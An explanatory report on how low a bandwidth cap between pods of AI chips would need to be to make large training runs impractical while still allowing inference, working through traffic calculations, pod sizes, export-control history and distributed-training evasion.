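# How low a bandwidth cap on AI chips must be to stop large training runs

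## What a bandwidth cap is and what it is meant to stop

A bandwidth cap limits how fast AI chips, or groups of them, may exchange data with one another. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train large AI models and run them for users. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of these chips for months, and the chips exchange enormous amounts of data throughout. Serving a finished model requires far less traffic between groups of chips. A cap between those two levels would let a data centre serve models but make it too slow to contribute usefully to a large training run.

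The idea of a bandwidth cap comes from research on how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement to pause or slow AI development. A cap is attractive for this purpose because inspectors can check it by examining cables, switches and traffic counters, without seeing the model, the code or the data. The cap must be low enough to stop large training runs but high enough to keep the uses that the agreement permits practical.

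### What the chips send each other

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the chips first run a batch of text through the layers and compare the model's predictions with the tokens that came next (the forward pass). They then work back through the layers from the errors (the backward pass) to calculate the gradient, a set of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the change each needs. Finally they apply the changes (the update), which completes one training step, and start on the next batch.

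To finish training in months rather than centuries, developers run many copies of the model at once, each on different text. The copies must start every step with the same parameters, or they become separate models that have each learned from only a small part of the data. So at the end of each backward pass, the copies average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. This creates heavy traffic because the gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, each copy sends about 810 GB and receives the same amount every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 GB/s in each direction.

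Inference, the use of a finished model, requires only the forward pass, and the parameters stay fixed. Copies of the model serving different users don't depend on each other's results, so there is nothing to average. Only the text of prompts and answers crosses the boundary of each group of chips, and a token from Llama's vocabulary fits in 17 bits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 GPUs reading prompts at full speed uses 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than exchanging gradients requires.

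That estimate is theoretical, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the difference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. On two servers with two GPUs each, they found about 1 GB/s between the servers during training and 10 KB/s during inference. The exact factor of 100,000 does not carry over from four GPUs and small models to a frontier data centre, but the reason for the gap does. Developers can narrow the gap by reducing the bandwidth training needs, mainly by having the copies exchange results less often (low-communication training).

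### Pods, and four ways to divide the work

Data centres link some chips faster than others. A pod is a group of chips joined by fast links, with a slower link to everything outside. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes how Meta arranges its research clusters. A very fast switch connects the eight GPUs in a server, two servers fill a rack, ten racks make a pod, and traffic between pods passes through another level of switches. Newer hardware fits more fast-linked GPUs into a rack. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs share one set of fast links at 1.8 TB/s per GPU.

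Builders arrange networks this way because of how developers divide the work of training. Developers usually combine four ways of dividing it.

In data parallelism, described above, several copies of the model train on different data and combine their gradients. Each copy sends a large volume of gradients, but only once per step.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip computes a partial result from its slice, and the chips must combine these results within every layer before starting the next. This makes tensor parallelism the most demanding of the four on the links between chips, so developers run it over the fastest links they have.

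Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive blocks and places them on different chips or pods. Each block sends its activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next) to the next block, and gradients travel back the other way.

The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so every token's activations travel to the experts chosen for it and then back.

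*UB-Mesh (2025)*, which proposes a data-centre network design, reports that the heaviest traffic stays within clusters of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, while data parallelism accounts for less than 2% of the total but usually has to travel far. A cap on the link out of a pod would therefore leave most of a training run's traffic alone and restrict the small remainder that lets many pods work on the same run.

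The right size for a pod depends on what it is allowed to do. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that one copy of a large model occupies dozens to low hundreds of chips, in both training and serving. Scher and Thiergart use a pod of 128 GPUs because each copy of Llama occupied that many during most of its training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* defines a pod as the smallest arrangement that can serve a model of some fixed maximum size with reasonable efficiency, for example one rack of 72 GPUs.

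### Units, and how they mislead

Network engineers count in bits (b) per second, while people who work with models and files mostly count in bytes (B), which are eight bits each. A cap of 1 Gb/s on a pod of 72 GPUs is therefore 125 MB/s for the pod, or about 14 Mb/s for each GPU (own calculation). Misreading the cap as 1 Gb/s per GPU would let the pod send 72 times as much data, and misreading it as 1 GB/s per GPU would let it send 576 times as much.

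An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page for the 72-GPU rack mistakenly gives its total bandwidth as over 1 petabyte per second, instead of about 1 petabit per second. The 72 GPUs have 1.8 TB/s each, for a total of about 130 TB/s.

Bandwidth figures also differ by a factor of two depending on whether they count one direction or both. NVIDIA's 1.8 TB/s counts both sending and receiving, so each GPU can send at 0.9 TB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and get 260 GB/s for a ten-second step, counting both directions. Per direction, that is about 134 GB/s, almost exactly what Scher and Thiergart calculated for Llama.

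The effect of a cap also depends on the time over which traffic is averaged. Training traffic comes in bursts, with pauses while the chips compute. The monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built took a reading every 15 seconds, so their training runs appear as a flat line at about 2 GB/s, although the link carried short bursts near its full speed. A cap of 1 MB/s averaged over an hour allows a single burst of 3.6 GB, which a cap of 1 MB/s enforced at every instant would prevent (own calculation). Their prototype has one alert for rates above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. The second is equivalent to an average of 0.56 MB/s, or 4.4 Mb/s, so it is stricter for steady traffic. A figure for a cap should therefore state its direction, its boundary (chip or pod) and its averaging time.

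### Where the idea comes from, and who would want it

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the "Fixed Set" in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only with the others in that pod. Links within the pod are fast, but communication with anything outside it is severely limited. The chips test themselves for altered firmware or added members and stop working if they find any. The paper also describes a looser variant, the adjustable cap. Every chip carries a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it connects to. A regulator can raise or lower the limit on how many chips an owner may connect, or on their total bandwidth.

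Both versions need hardware with the limit built in. Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network so that it could also cover chips already in use. Each pod gets a physical switch with two positions, an ordinary fast one (400 Gb/s in their example) and a very slow one (1 Mb/s). Cameras and random inspections confirm which position it is in. They think engineers could have this ready in under two years. However, a government that leaves the agreement can flip the switches back to the fast position.

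The United States used the interconnect speed of individual chips as a criterion in its 2022 export controls, though for a different purpose. It dropped the criterion a year later as too easy to game, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of those rules by the think tank CSIS.

The most likely users of a bandwidth cap are the parties to an agreement against large training runs, and whoever verifies it for them. Scher and Thiergart have the United States and China in mind, each wanting proof that the other is complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts computing power among the most promising places to look for such proof, partly because frontier AI requires it. O'Gara and colleagues point to the logic of arms races, in which each side continues because it suspects that the other has not stopped. A company could also adopt a cap voluntarily, to show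 that it uses a particular data centre only to serve customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the two roles the prover, who owns the chips and reports on them, and the verifier, who sets the limit and checks the reports.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include the Fixed Set in their plan for a global "Compute Pause Button". They expect only modest benefits from it, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed, and they would use it only alongside mechanisms that count total computation. Their concern is reasonable, but a hundredfold saving closes only part of a roughly millionfold gap, so it is a stronger objection to a generous cap than to a very low one.

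### When a cap binds

Even a very low cap slows a large training run but does not make it impossible. The gradients still arrive, but late, and the chips sit idle until they do. The useful measure is the slowdown factor, which is how many times longer the run takes under the cap than on the same chips without it.

Suppose that each pod has to send D bytes per exchange, that it computes for T seconds between exchanges, and that the cap is B bytes per second. The transfer then takes D/B seconds. If the chips can go on computing while the data moves, which engineers call overlap, the run slows down only once the transfer takes longer than the computation:

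slowdown = D / (B × T), or 1 if that is smaller.

If the chips can send data while they compute, the cap slows training only when the sending time, D/B, exceeds the computing time, T. If they have to compute first and send afterwards, training takes 1 + D / (B × T) times as long as the computing alone.

In the Llama run, each pod had 810 GB to send every 6.2 seconds. Under a cap of 1 Gb/s per pod, one exchange would take 6,480 seconds, slowing the run by a factor of about 1,000 (own calculation). No developer would accept that, because one pod training alone, without sending any data, would finish sooner. The run had somewhat over 120 copies, so a single pod would take only that many times as long.

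This limits how much any cap can slow training. The reference run here is 1e27 operations in 90 days on about 440 pods of 72 GPUs, which is ten times the number of operations at which the former US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model. If the model fits in a single pod's memory, that pod could complete the run alone in 440 times as long, or 108 years, so a cap cannot slow the run by more than a factor of 440. At a slowdown of 100, all 440 pods together do as much work as four or five pods would without a cap (own calculation).

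Scher and Thiergart aim for a slowdown of about 100 times. They assume a violator has already cut the Llama run's traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB/s per pod in each direction, and they set the cap at roughly a hundredth of that, 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). The cap is still above the 85 KB/s that they allow for inference. They present it as an illustration and say that a real limit would need the developers' own data.

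The slowdown factor has to be large because a government or rich company determined to cheat could plan around a small one. A slowdown of 2 turns the 90 days of the reference run into six months, and a slowdown of 5 turns them into fifteen. Under a pause, the violator's rivals would not be advancing, so the delay would not put it behind. It could also buy more chips to make up for the slowdown. Scher and Thiergart make this point about a different way of cheating, in which the owner runs the chips at half their normal load so that training looks like inference. The violator then needs twice the time or twice the chips, and they doubt that this would deter a state. General growth in computing also offsets some of the delay. The largest training runs have grown more than fourfold a year, by the figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, and at that pace a slowdown of 5 amounts to about fourteen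 months of growth (own calculation). A slowdown of 100 amounts to more than three years of growth and would stretch the reference run to almost 25 years.

Still, nobody has derived the figure of 100 from a model of what deters a state. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who answer the objection that a violator could train for longer, also offer it only as an example. A slowdown of 20 would already stretch the reference run to five years, and the violator would have to keep the project funded and hidden the whole time. The better argument for 100 is that it leaves a margin for mistakes and for progress in training methods. With overlap, the slowdown shrinks in proportion to the amount of data that the pods have to send. If a new method cuts that amount to a tenth, a slowdown of 100 becomes 10, and the reference run still takes two and a half years. A slowdown of 20 would become 2, and the run would take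 six months.

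## Choosing where the cap applies: chip, server, pod or cluster

How much a cap slows training depends on how much data has to cross the capped links, so the first decision is which links to cap. The cap could cover every link of every chip, only the links that leave a server of eight chips, only those that leave a pod, or only those that leave the data centre. The last option can be ruled out because all 440 pods of the reference run could stand in one building, and a cap on the cables leaving that building would not slow the gradients passing between pods.

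### Why not cap every link

A limit on each chip's total traffic seems the simplest rule, because the manufacturer can build it in and nobody has to define a pod. But the limit applies equally to data sent to the next chip in the rack and data sent across the hall, and serving a large model depends heavily on fast links between neighbouring chips.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how fast a mixture-of-experts model can answer when its experts sit on separate chips. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where they work. In each layer, a token's activations travel to nine experts and back. The activations are about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two bytes on the way back. If each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, the traffic per layer is

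(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ≈ 6 MB.

DeepSeek alternates between two such batches, so that the GPUs can compute one while sending the other. Together, the batches require sending 12 MB per layer, or about 740 MB across the model's 61 layers, to give each user one more token. This takes 14.8 milliseconds over 50 GB/s links, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. Over the 900 GB/s links inside a 72-GPU rack, the limit is about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits are theoretical, and Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the second.

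By the same arithmetic, a modest service that gives each user 20 tokens per second needs about 15 GB/s per chip. The gradient exchange in the Llama run came to 131 GB/s for a group of 128 GPUs, or about 1 GB/s per GPU (own calculation). Serving a model can therefore take more bandwidth per chip than the exchange that the cap is meant to stop. The two models differ, and a chip that handled fewer tokens at once would send less. Even so, a cap on every link would cripple this kind of service before it stopped data-parallel training. The millionfold gap between training and inference exists only at the edge of a pod, because the traffic among the experts stays inside it.

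Each GPU's share of a 1 Gb/s rack cap is about 1.7 MB/s. If that were the limit on all its links, DeepSeek-V3 would take about seven minutes to produce each token, or 13 seconds if each chip handled only one token at a time (own calculation). A per-GPU cap does not have to cover every link, however. Lucid Computing proposes a per-GPU threshold that applies only to traffic leaving the pod.

### The 600 GB/s limit of 2022

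The US export rule of 2022 gives some idea of how a limit on individual chips works. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China and set a presumption that the bureau would refuse most applications. The rule covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast links. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, gives the link threshold as 600 GB/s, adding up both directions and all connections except those to memory. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* gives a lower threshold of 150 GB/s for a category under lighter controls.

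NVIDIA responded by making versions of its chips for China that fell just under the threshold. The A800 had 400 GB/s, according to CSIS. For the H800, NVIDIA cut the fast links between the GPUs in a server from 900 to 400 GB/s, according to Zhao and colleagues. CSIS gives 300 GB/s for the H800, but Zhao and colleagues are DeepSeek engineers who worked with the chips. These figures count both directions, so an H800 can send at 200 GB/s in theory and about 160 GB/s in practice. Chinese companies could buy H800s for nearly seven months before the United States blocked the sales, according to the think tank IFP.

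DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. The whole training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and the main phase covered 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months (DeepSeek, 2024). The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the computation small for a model of this size. Training took about 3.3e24 operations, and the reference run takes 300 times as many.

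DeepSeek's engineers designed both the model and the training around the slow links. They avoided tensor parallelism, which the links would have slowed most. They divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. The traffic between experts would then have taken about as long as the computation, so they wrote a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so that one communicates while the other computes. They also allowed each token to be sent to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server, and the faster links inside the server carry it to the right GPUs. They sent outgoing activations as one-byte numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

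All of this took computing power as well as engineering effort. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each GPU for moving data. It didn't repeat the run on chips with full-speed links, so the exact slowdown from the limit is unknown. The main phase averaged about 340 trillion operations per second per GPU, while a chip of this type can reach at most 1,980 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. Even if the slow links had caused all of the lost speed, they would have slowed the run by less than a factor of six (own calculation). The true factor is surely much smaller, because no large run gets close to a chip's peak speed.

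Part of the explanation is that the limit was generous. The H800's 200 GB/s in each direction is about 115,000 times the 1.7 MB/s per GPU that a 1 Gb/s cap on a rack allows (own calculation). NVIDIA also slowed the wrong links for stopping a large run. It slowed the connections inside the server, but each GPU could still have its own 50 GB/s connection to other servers. Zhao and colleagues describe these outside connections, eight per server, as compensation for the slower inside ones. A pod cap instead limits the connections leaving the pod and doesn't slow those inside it. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that a generous limit on chips won't stop a large run, but weak evidence that a strict limit on pods would fail.

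### What replaced it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped interconnect bandwidth from the chip criteria, the National Law Review reported. The bureau's stated reason, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI. CSIS adds that sellers could evade the limit by understating the interconnect speed or by marketing chips with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could change after the sale. The bureau replaced bandwidth with performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was meant to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to match the performance of a restricted one.

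Limits on a chip's specifications leave its designers a lot of freedom. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best designs that comply with US limits on processing performance, device bandwidth and performance density. Their optimised designs were 4% faster at processing prompts and 27% faster at generating answers than a restricted baseline chip. They also found that a chip's performance on real workloads is much easier to predict when limits cover architectural features as well as theoretical computing speed, rather than speed alone. These results concern inference and don't show how well such chips would train. A similar example already on the market is NVIDIA's H20, which the chip criteria mostly exempted. According to IFP, it is slower than the H100 at training but 20% faster at inference.

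When IFP described the rules in 2025, they restricted chips by processing performance and performance density, with no limit on interconnect. A separate rule restricts exports for use in Chinese supercomputers above certain performance thresholds. IFP calculated that buyers of 1.3 million H20s would have had to spread them over about 500 data centres to stay below those thresholds. This rule limits clusters, but by computing performance rather than link speed. Washington revised its chip controls in 2023 and 2024, so anyone who wants a legal precedent for an interconnect limit in late 2026 would need to check the current text.

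The ways of gaming the 2022 threshold matter for a pod cap too. If the owner can configure a link's speed, a cap on it offers little assurance unless the verifier controls the setting, which is why Scher and Thiergart want a physical switch with cameras on it. But a cap on a data centre's network is easier to tighten than a threshold for chips, because the parties to an agreement can lower the limit on a link without replacing any chips, provided that they have agreed in advance who may do so. When NVIDIA designed chips to fit under the 2022 threshold, the government had to write a new rule, and by then it could do little about chips already sold.

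### Which chips may stay outside

A pod cap restricts only the chips that the verifier knows about, so an agreement needs a second boundary, between groups of chips that owners must declare and groups too small to matter. This boundary can also depend on bandwidth, because a hundred chips in a hundred unconnected offices are less worrying than a hundred in one rack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted such an agreement. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of what owners must register, which is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100 GPUs. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gb/s, or if they work together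 over a network. The drafters chose 25 Gb/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any home or office internet connection. This threshold is 25 times the 1 Gb/s cap in the example above, but it helps to decide which chips inspectors can see and should not be taken as a speed at which large training runs become impractical.

The third condition already covers chips that train a model together over slow connections. But if inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, MIRI, 2026) estimates how much a developer could achieve this way by simulating a run spread over many sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s and an ordinary 100 Mb/s internet connection. The simulation starts from the total computation and subtracts what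 the run loses because the copies of the model exchange results rarely, compress them heavily, and drift apart when there are many copies. This drift causes the largest loss in most of the cases Rahman examined.

The simulated runs exceeded the computing thresholds in existing laws and in MIRI's own draft, at several times the cost of training in one place. Cutting the connection speed from 100 to 10 Mb/s multiplies the cost by far more than ten. Latency hardly matters, because each transfer takes much longer than a signal's round trip. A cap therefore has to restrict the data rate, since adding latency would achieve little.

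Rahman fitted the simulation's main losses to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real distributed run used about a hundredth of the computation that Rahman expects to be feasible. Some assumptions also favour the developer, such as enough fresh training data and up to two years to finish. Rahman considers it robust that distributed training can cross the thresholds but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact values above 1e26 operations, and the reference run is ten times larger than that. The simulation is good enough evidence to reject the idea that weakly connected chips are harmless, but not to estimate how long the reference run would take.

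In response, MIRI added a memory limit to its definition. A set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the amount in 16 H100s) now has to register even if its computing power is below the threshold. Memory determines how large a model each site can train, and some chips have much more of it than others for the same computing speed. MIRI estimates that with this change, a secret run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

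Rahman's result is also relevant to declared pods. By the figures in the paper, a 72-GPU rack has about ten times the computing speed of 16 H100s, and a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack is ten times a 100 Mb/s internet connection. A rack under that cap would therefore have about as much bandwidth for its computing speed as one of the simulated sites (own calculation). The rack also has more memory, and a run on racks needs fewer copies, which reduces the largest of Rahman's losses. So a cap at the level of home internet may not be low enough, even though it is much slower than a data centre's normal links.

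Rahman ranks bandwidth caps among the least useful countermeasures, arguing that a hidden site can buy a faster internet connection and that no government could audit every broadband customer. This is convincing for hidden sites, but it doesn't apply to a declared data centre, where an inspector can follow the cable to the switch. The risk of hidden sites does mean that a pod cap depends on a reliable register of chips. If a large share of the world's AI chips is missing from the register, the limit on the rest matters much less.

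### How large a pod may be

A pod's size determines the largest model it can serve and the largest it can train without sending anything through the capped link. Both limits depend mainly on the pod's memory.

For serving, a pod has to hold the model's parameters, which take one byte each in the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses. It also has to hold a KV cache for every conversation in progress, which stores intermediate results so that the pod doesn't reprocess the earlier text for each new token. The cache takes 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Zhao and colleagues. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 66 GB for Llama (own calculation). Reserving half the memory for conversations is a reasonable rule of thumb.

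Training stores several numbers for every parameter. DeepSeek used four bytes each for a precise copy of the parameter and its gradient, two bytes each for two running averages that determine the size of the next update, and one byte for the working copy used in most of the calculations, a total of 13 bytes. A more cautious developer would need 16, with four bytes each for the precise copy and the two averages, and two each for the gradient and the working copy. Storing the parameter, the gradient and both averages at two bytes each takes only 8 (own calculation). The table applies this range of 8 to 16 bytes to three sizes of pod, using the memory per chip that Rahman lists.

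| Pod | Memory | Largest model it can serve | Largest model it can train alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 0.64 TB | 320 billion parameters | 40 to 80 billion |
| 72 GPUs (one GB200 rack) | 13.8 TB | 6.9 trillion | 0.9 to 1.7 trillion |
| 128 H100s | 10.2 TB | 5.1 trillion | 0.6 to 1.3 trillion |

All of these figures are our own calculations, and the ones for training are rough. Activations also take up memory, which lowers the training figures, but a developer can free up space by moving some stored values to the server's CPU memory. DeepSeek did this with an extra averaged copy of the parameters and lost no time.

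A cap around each server would keep training small, but it would also prevent companies from serving the larger models normally. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 GB for its parameters alone, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server of eight H100s. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the model on a cheap machine with a single consumer GPU, but its speed of nearly 20 tokens per second is enough for one person and far too low for a company with millions of customers.

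A cap around each rack has the opposite problem, because a rack that can serve a model of several trillion parameters could also train DeepSeek-V3. Training would take 8.7 TB of memory at 13 bytes per parameter, which fits in one rack. At the speed assumed for the reference run, the rack would finish in a little over four months (own calculation). No limit on the rack's outside link would affect this training run.

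DeepSeek's practice suggests that efficient service needs more chips than memory alone would require. In 2024 it used groups of 32 GPUs to read prompts and groups of at least 320 to write the answers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a later arrangement in which the answer-writing group has 144. Spreading the experts over so many chips helps DeepSeek serve many users at once. The two groups should also share a pod, because otherwise the KV cache of every prompt has to pass through the capped link.

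By that standard a pod of 72 or 128 chips looks too small, but the number of chips is a poor measure of a pod's capacity. DeepSeek's 144 GPUs are H800s with 80 GB of memory each, or 11.5 TB in total. The 72 newer GPUs in a GB200 rack have more total memory and slightly more total computing speed than those 144 (own calculation). An agreement that fixed pod size at 128 chips would therefore permit larger models with each new generation of hardware.

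The word "pod" is no safer as a legal term, because manufacturers use it for very different things. A Google TPU v5p pod, in Rahman's list, has 8,960 chips and 851 TB of memory, and it equals about 25 of the 72-GPU racks in computing speed. Seventeen or eighteen such pods could do the reference run in 90 days, so no cap on the links between them could slow it by more than a factor of 18 (own calculation), let alone 100. Pod size therefore needs a limit in both terabytes of memory and operations per second.

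The memory limit can be based on the largest model that the agreement allows companies to serve. At one byte per parameter, plus an equal amount of memory for conversations, a model of one trillion parameters needs 2 TB, which is the memory of about 11 of the chips in a GB200 rack or 25 H100s. A pod of that size could train a model of only 125 to 250 billion parameters by itself (own calculation). But serving would become slower or more expensive, because the model's experts would be spread across far fewer chips than DeepSeek uses, and the pod's boundary would cut through the rack's fast links. A boundary around the whole rack would be easier to inspect and would hamper inference less, but it would let each rack train a model of about a trillion parameters on its own.

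## How much bandwidth ordinary large-scale training needs

Suppose the cap applies to the link out of each rack, and each rack trains a complete copy of the model. For ordinary data-parallel training, each rack then needs bandwidth equal to the size of the gradient divided by the time a step takes.

### The formula

The length of a training step depends on how much arithmetic it contains, almost all of which is multiplying activations by parameters and adding up the results. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*). The backward pass takes twice as much work because the chips calculate one gradient for the parameters, to update them, and another for the activations, to pass back to the previous layer. The two passes together take six operations per parameter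 per token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the experts, so only the active parameters count towards the arithmetic. The count of six leaves out some smaller operations, mainly the part of each layer that compares a token with the tokens before it. Including them would make each step a little longer and the required bandwidth a little lower.

The global batch is the number of tokens that all the copies together process in one step. If the whole cluster performs C operations per second, then

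step time = 6 × active parameters × global batch / C.

The gradient has one number for every parameter, active or not, because a batch of millions of tokens gives every expert something to do. Its size in bytes is

gradient size = total parameters × bits per number / 8.

Dividing the second by the first gives the bandwidth that each pod needs in each direction:

bytes per second = (total / active parameters) × bits per number × C / (48 × global batch).

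This assumes that each pod sends its gradient once and receives the average once, which requires a central server to do the adding. Developers more often use a ring all-reduce, in which the pods do the adding. Each pod cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are pods, and the pieces travel around a circle of pods twice. On the first trip, each pod adds its own numbers to the pieces that reach it, and on the second, every pod collects the totals. Each pod sends almost twice as much data as the gradient contains, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove that pods can't send less unless another device in the network does the adding.

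The lower figure is the right one for setting a cap, because a violator short of bandwidth would use a central server. Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator has one outside the monitored data centre, with no limit on its connection. The server wouldn't need an exceptional connection. If 440 pods each send 1 Gb/s, it receives 440 Gb/s in total, slightly more than a single 400 Gb/s link can carry (own calculation).

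### What the formula implies

The bandwidth needed to train a dense model, one that uses all of its parameters for every token, doesn't depend on the model's size. A larger model has more gradient to send, but each step takes proportionally longer. On the reference run's cluster, a dense model with one trillion parameters would have 2 TB to send every 3 seconds, and a model half that size would have 1 TB to send every 1.5 seconds (own calculation). A violator therefore can't get under the cap by training a smaller dense model with the same batch and total computation.

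A mixture-of-experts model needs more bandwidth than a dense model because it sends gradients for all its parameters but computes with only a fraction of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses per token, so it needs 18 times the bandwidth of a dense model trained on the same cluster with the same batch size.

At a fixed global batch size, the bandwidth each pod needs also grows in proportion to the cluster's computing speed. Adding pods shortens each step, but each pod must still send a whole gradient every step. A run with ten times as many pods therefore needs ten times as much bandwidth out of each pod, and a hundred times as much in total. As a result, a cap slows large runs more than small ones.

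The same effect limits training even without a cap. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run can get on H100-class hardware before moving data leaves the chips idle much of the time. They put the limit at about 1e28 operations, ten times the reference run, and considered runs above about 1e31 infeasible at any level of efficiency. Their estimate is theoretical and very sensitive to its assumptions. For example, they assumed a batch of about 4 million tokens, and larger batches would allow much larger runs.

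### The reference run

The reference run comes from Lucid Computing, whose engineers assume that a 72-GPU rack sustains 2.88e17 operations per second. This is 40% of its theoretical peak, in line with the 38 to 43% that they cite for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run. To finish in 90 days, the whole cluster has to perform 1.29e20 operations per second. With a dense model, 16-bit gradients and 64 million tokens per batch, each pod needs

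16 × 1.29e20 / (48 × 64,000,000) ≈ 670 GB/s

in each direction, or about 9 GB/s per GPU (own calculation). An ordinary data centre can provide this, since even the GPUs that DeepSeek used had outside connections of 50 GB/s each. A ring all-reduce would take 1.3 TB/s per pod, or 19 GB/s per GPU, which also fits.

The 2024 Llama run is the best-documented large dense training run to compare this with. Each batch had 16 million tokens and took 6.2 seconds, which comes to about 6.3e18 operations per second. The reference run is 20 times as fast and has batches four times as large, so it should need about five times the 131 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for Llama, and it does. They also assumed 16 bits per number for Llama, but as a guess about future practice. At 32 bits, both figures would double.

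The batch of 64 million tokens is the least certain number in the calculation. Falcon-180B, an older model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use as an example, used batches of 4 million tokens. With Llama's batch of 16 million tokens, each pod in the reference run would need 2.7 TB/s. So 64 million is a fairly generous assumption for the violator.

Lucid Computing calculated the traffic for a different model on the same racks. The model has 60 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and one copy needs 36 racks. With 8-bit gradients and a ring all-reduce, each rack sends 3.3 TB per 9.3-second step, or about 360 GB/s. The formula gives the same rate after doubling its result for the ring and dividing it among the 36 racks (own calculation). The 360 GB/s figure is within a factor of two of the figure for the dense model above, though the models are very different.

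Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is lower, at a rounded 100 GB/s. They assumed a ten-second step as a reasonable order of magnitude and did not calculate it from the speed of a cluster. At 64 million tokens per batch, a ten-second step for this model requires about 1.4e18 operations per second, which five of the reference run's racks could provide. DeepSeek's own 2,048 GPUs provided about half that. On all 440 racks, a step would take 0.11 seconds, and each rack would need 12 TB/s (own calculation). Their estimate is therefore sensible for a run of DeepSeek's size but about a hundred times too low for a model of this type on a frontier cluster.

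Ordinary links couldn't carry 12 TB/s out of a rack, since that is 170 GB/s per GPU. A developer training such a model would spread each copy over several racks, as in Lucid Computing's example, so that each rack sends only its share of the gradient.

### Fully sharded training

So far, each pod has stored everything needed to train its copy of the model. Developers often save memory by sharding, which means dividing the stored numbers among the machines so that each keeps only part of them.

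The mildest version shards only what the chips need for the update, such as the precise copy of the parameters and the two running averages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe how to fit this into a ring all-reduce without adding traffic. After the first trip around the ring, each pod has the finished total for one slice of the gradient. It updates the parameters in that slice, and on the second trip the pods pass around updated parameters instead of gradient totals. Each pod then stores only about 4 bytes per parameter, for the working copy and the gradient, rather than 8 to 16. A rack with 13.8 TB of memory could then help train a dense model of about 3 trillion parameters, twice what it could train alone (own calculation). But the pods must exchange data at every step, since no pod can update the whole model by itself.

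Fully sharded training also divides the working copy among the pods, so no pod ever has the whole model. Before computing a layer, each pod has to collect the layer's parameters from all the other pods, and it deletes them afterwards to free memory. Pods do this in both the forward and backward passes. They then send the layer's gradients to the pods that store the matching slices. Each step therefore requires three transfers the size of the model, compared with two for a ring all-reduce and one with a central server. In the reference run, each pod would need about 2 TB/s (own calculation). If the pods process the batch in several portions to save memory, they may have to collect the parameters again for each portion.

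Lucid Computing estimates that training its 60-trillion-parameter model would require transferring 120 TB per pod per step for the parameters alone, even at one byte each. At 1 Gb/s, this would take 11 days for a step with nine seconds of computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used fully sharded training, which partly explains why a model with only 8 billion parameters produced 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic between two servers.

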